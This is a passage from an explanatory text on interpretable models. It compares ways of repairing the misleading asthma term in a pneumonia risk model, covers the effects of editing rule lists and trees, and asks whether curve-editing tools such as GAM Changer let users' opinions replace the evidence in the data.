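| Wheezing only | 700 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Asthma only | 280 | 10 | 3.6% |
| Asthma and wheezing | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |

Logistic regression fits these data exactly:

log-odds of death = −2.20 − 1.10 × asthma + 0.41 × wheezing.

Wheezing is a warning sign, and asthma appears to protect patients because of the care they receive. The next table gives the predictions after each repair.

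| Repair | Weight on wheezing | Asthma and wheezing | Wheezing only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.41 | 5.3% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Set the centred asthma term to zero | +0.41 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| Redraw it so that asthma adds 0.61 | +0.41 | 23.5% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
| Drop the asthma feature and refit | −0.08 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Refit without asthmatic patients | +0.41 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 10.0% |
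| Relabel asthmatics as deaths and refit | +0.41 | near 100% | 14.3% | 10.0% |

Dropping the asthma feature and refitting is the worst of these repairs, although it may look the most thorough. Most wheezing patients in the data have asthma, so the refitted model gives wheezing a negative weight that reflects the effect of their treatment. A reader who checked for an asthma term would find nothing wrong. The model still underestimates the risk for asthmatics who wheeze, and it now does the same for the 700 patients who wheeze without having asthma, whose risk the original model had estimated correctly.

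In the real pneumonia data, chronic lung disease and the number of illnesses a patient has could take over part of asthma's effect in the same way. The ordinary test would not reveal this, because refitting makes the model predict the recorded deaths as well as it can without the asthma feature. On such records, the refitted model should score at least as well as one with the asthma term set to zero.

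Setting the term to zero does not change the weight on wheezing, but it has a smaller side effect. In a centred term, patients without asthma have a contribution of +0.14, which balances the negative contribution for asthmatics. Removing both keeps the average prediction close to the recorded death rate (9.5 against 9.7 per cent), which is why Caruana and colleagues say that a term can be removed without biasing the predictions. But it also lowers the predicted risk for all 8,700 patients without asthma. To avoid this, the modeller can give asthmatics the same contribution as everyone else, which in this example produces the same predictions as refitting without asthmatic patients. If the model includes functions of feature pairs, any pair that includes asthma needs the same treatment.

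Of these repairs, only redrawing the term can make the model predict the higher risk that asthmatics would face at home. The 0.61 comes from the earlier invented example, where the death rates at home were known, but real hospital records do not contain that number.

Relabelling asthmatics as deaths makes the model predict certain death for every asthmatic. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this confuses care with death. If the modeller also removes the asthma feature, the false deaths raise the predicted risk for patients who wheeze, to 64 per cent for one who doesn't have asthma.

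Refitting is safer when the remaining features are core features rather than proxies for the cue. In the example with grass and three body features, the weights on the outline, head and coat are the same whether or not the model includes grass. Setting the grass weight to zero and refitting without grass therefore both give 93.9 per cent accuracy on every kind of farm.

A rule list is harder to edit, because deleting a rule passes its cases on to the next one. The three-rule list for the same photographs predicts "cow" if all three body features are present, "not a cow" if none is, and otherwise "cow" only if there is grass. Without the grass rule, it labels every animal with one or two body features "not a cow". The list no longer depends on grass, but it misses 39 per cent of the cows and its accuracy is 80.5 per cent, so the modeller should refit it. Deleting a split near the top of a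 decision tree causes even more trouble, because all the branches below were chosen to fit that split.

### Whether edits replace data with opinion

Editing tools such as GAM Changer let people reshape an additive model's curves on screen. This makes corrections easy, but users may replace what the data show with their own opinions.

The objection is weak where the data barely determine the curve. In the lung-function example, models with a dip and models with an upward jump fitted almost equally well, so a user who flattens that part contradicts very little evidence. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* proposes letting users request such changes and then searching the nearly optimal models for one that meets the request. Users can see how much accuracy they would lose before adopting a change.

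The asthma term is different because the records clearly support its negative weight. Anyone who changes it has to argue that the records don't measure what the model should predict. That argument is sound in principle, and leaving the term alone also requires an assumption. Setting it to zero assumes that asthma makes no difference.

But an editor can be right that the label is wrong and still not know what the weight should be. If asthma itself protects some patients, which the later studies have not ruled out, a doctor who gives it a large positive weight could fill hospital beds with patients who would have been safe at home. This mistake would be less dangerous than sending sick patients away, which is a reason to prefer it under uncertainty.

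Evidence from outside the model can reduce disagreement. Treatment records, like those Lengerich and colleagues used for sodium and creatinine, could show whether patients with chest pain or chronic lung disease receive more care. An editor could also publish each change with its reason and the predictions it affects, so that other doctors can dispute it. Because the model is readable, they can at least see which number is in dispute.
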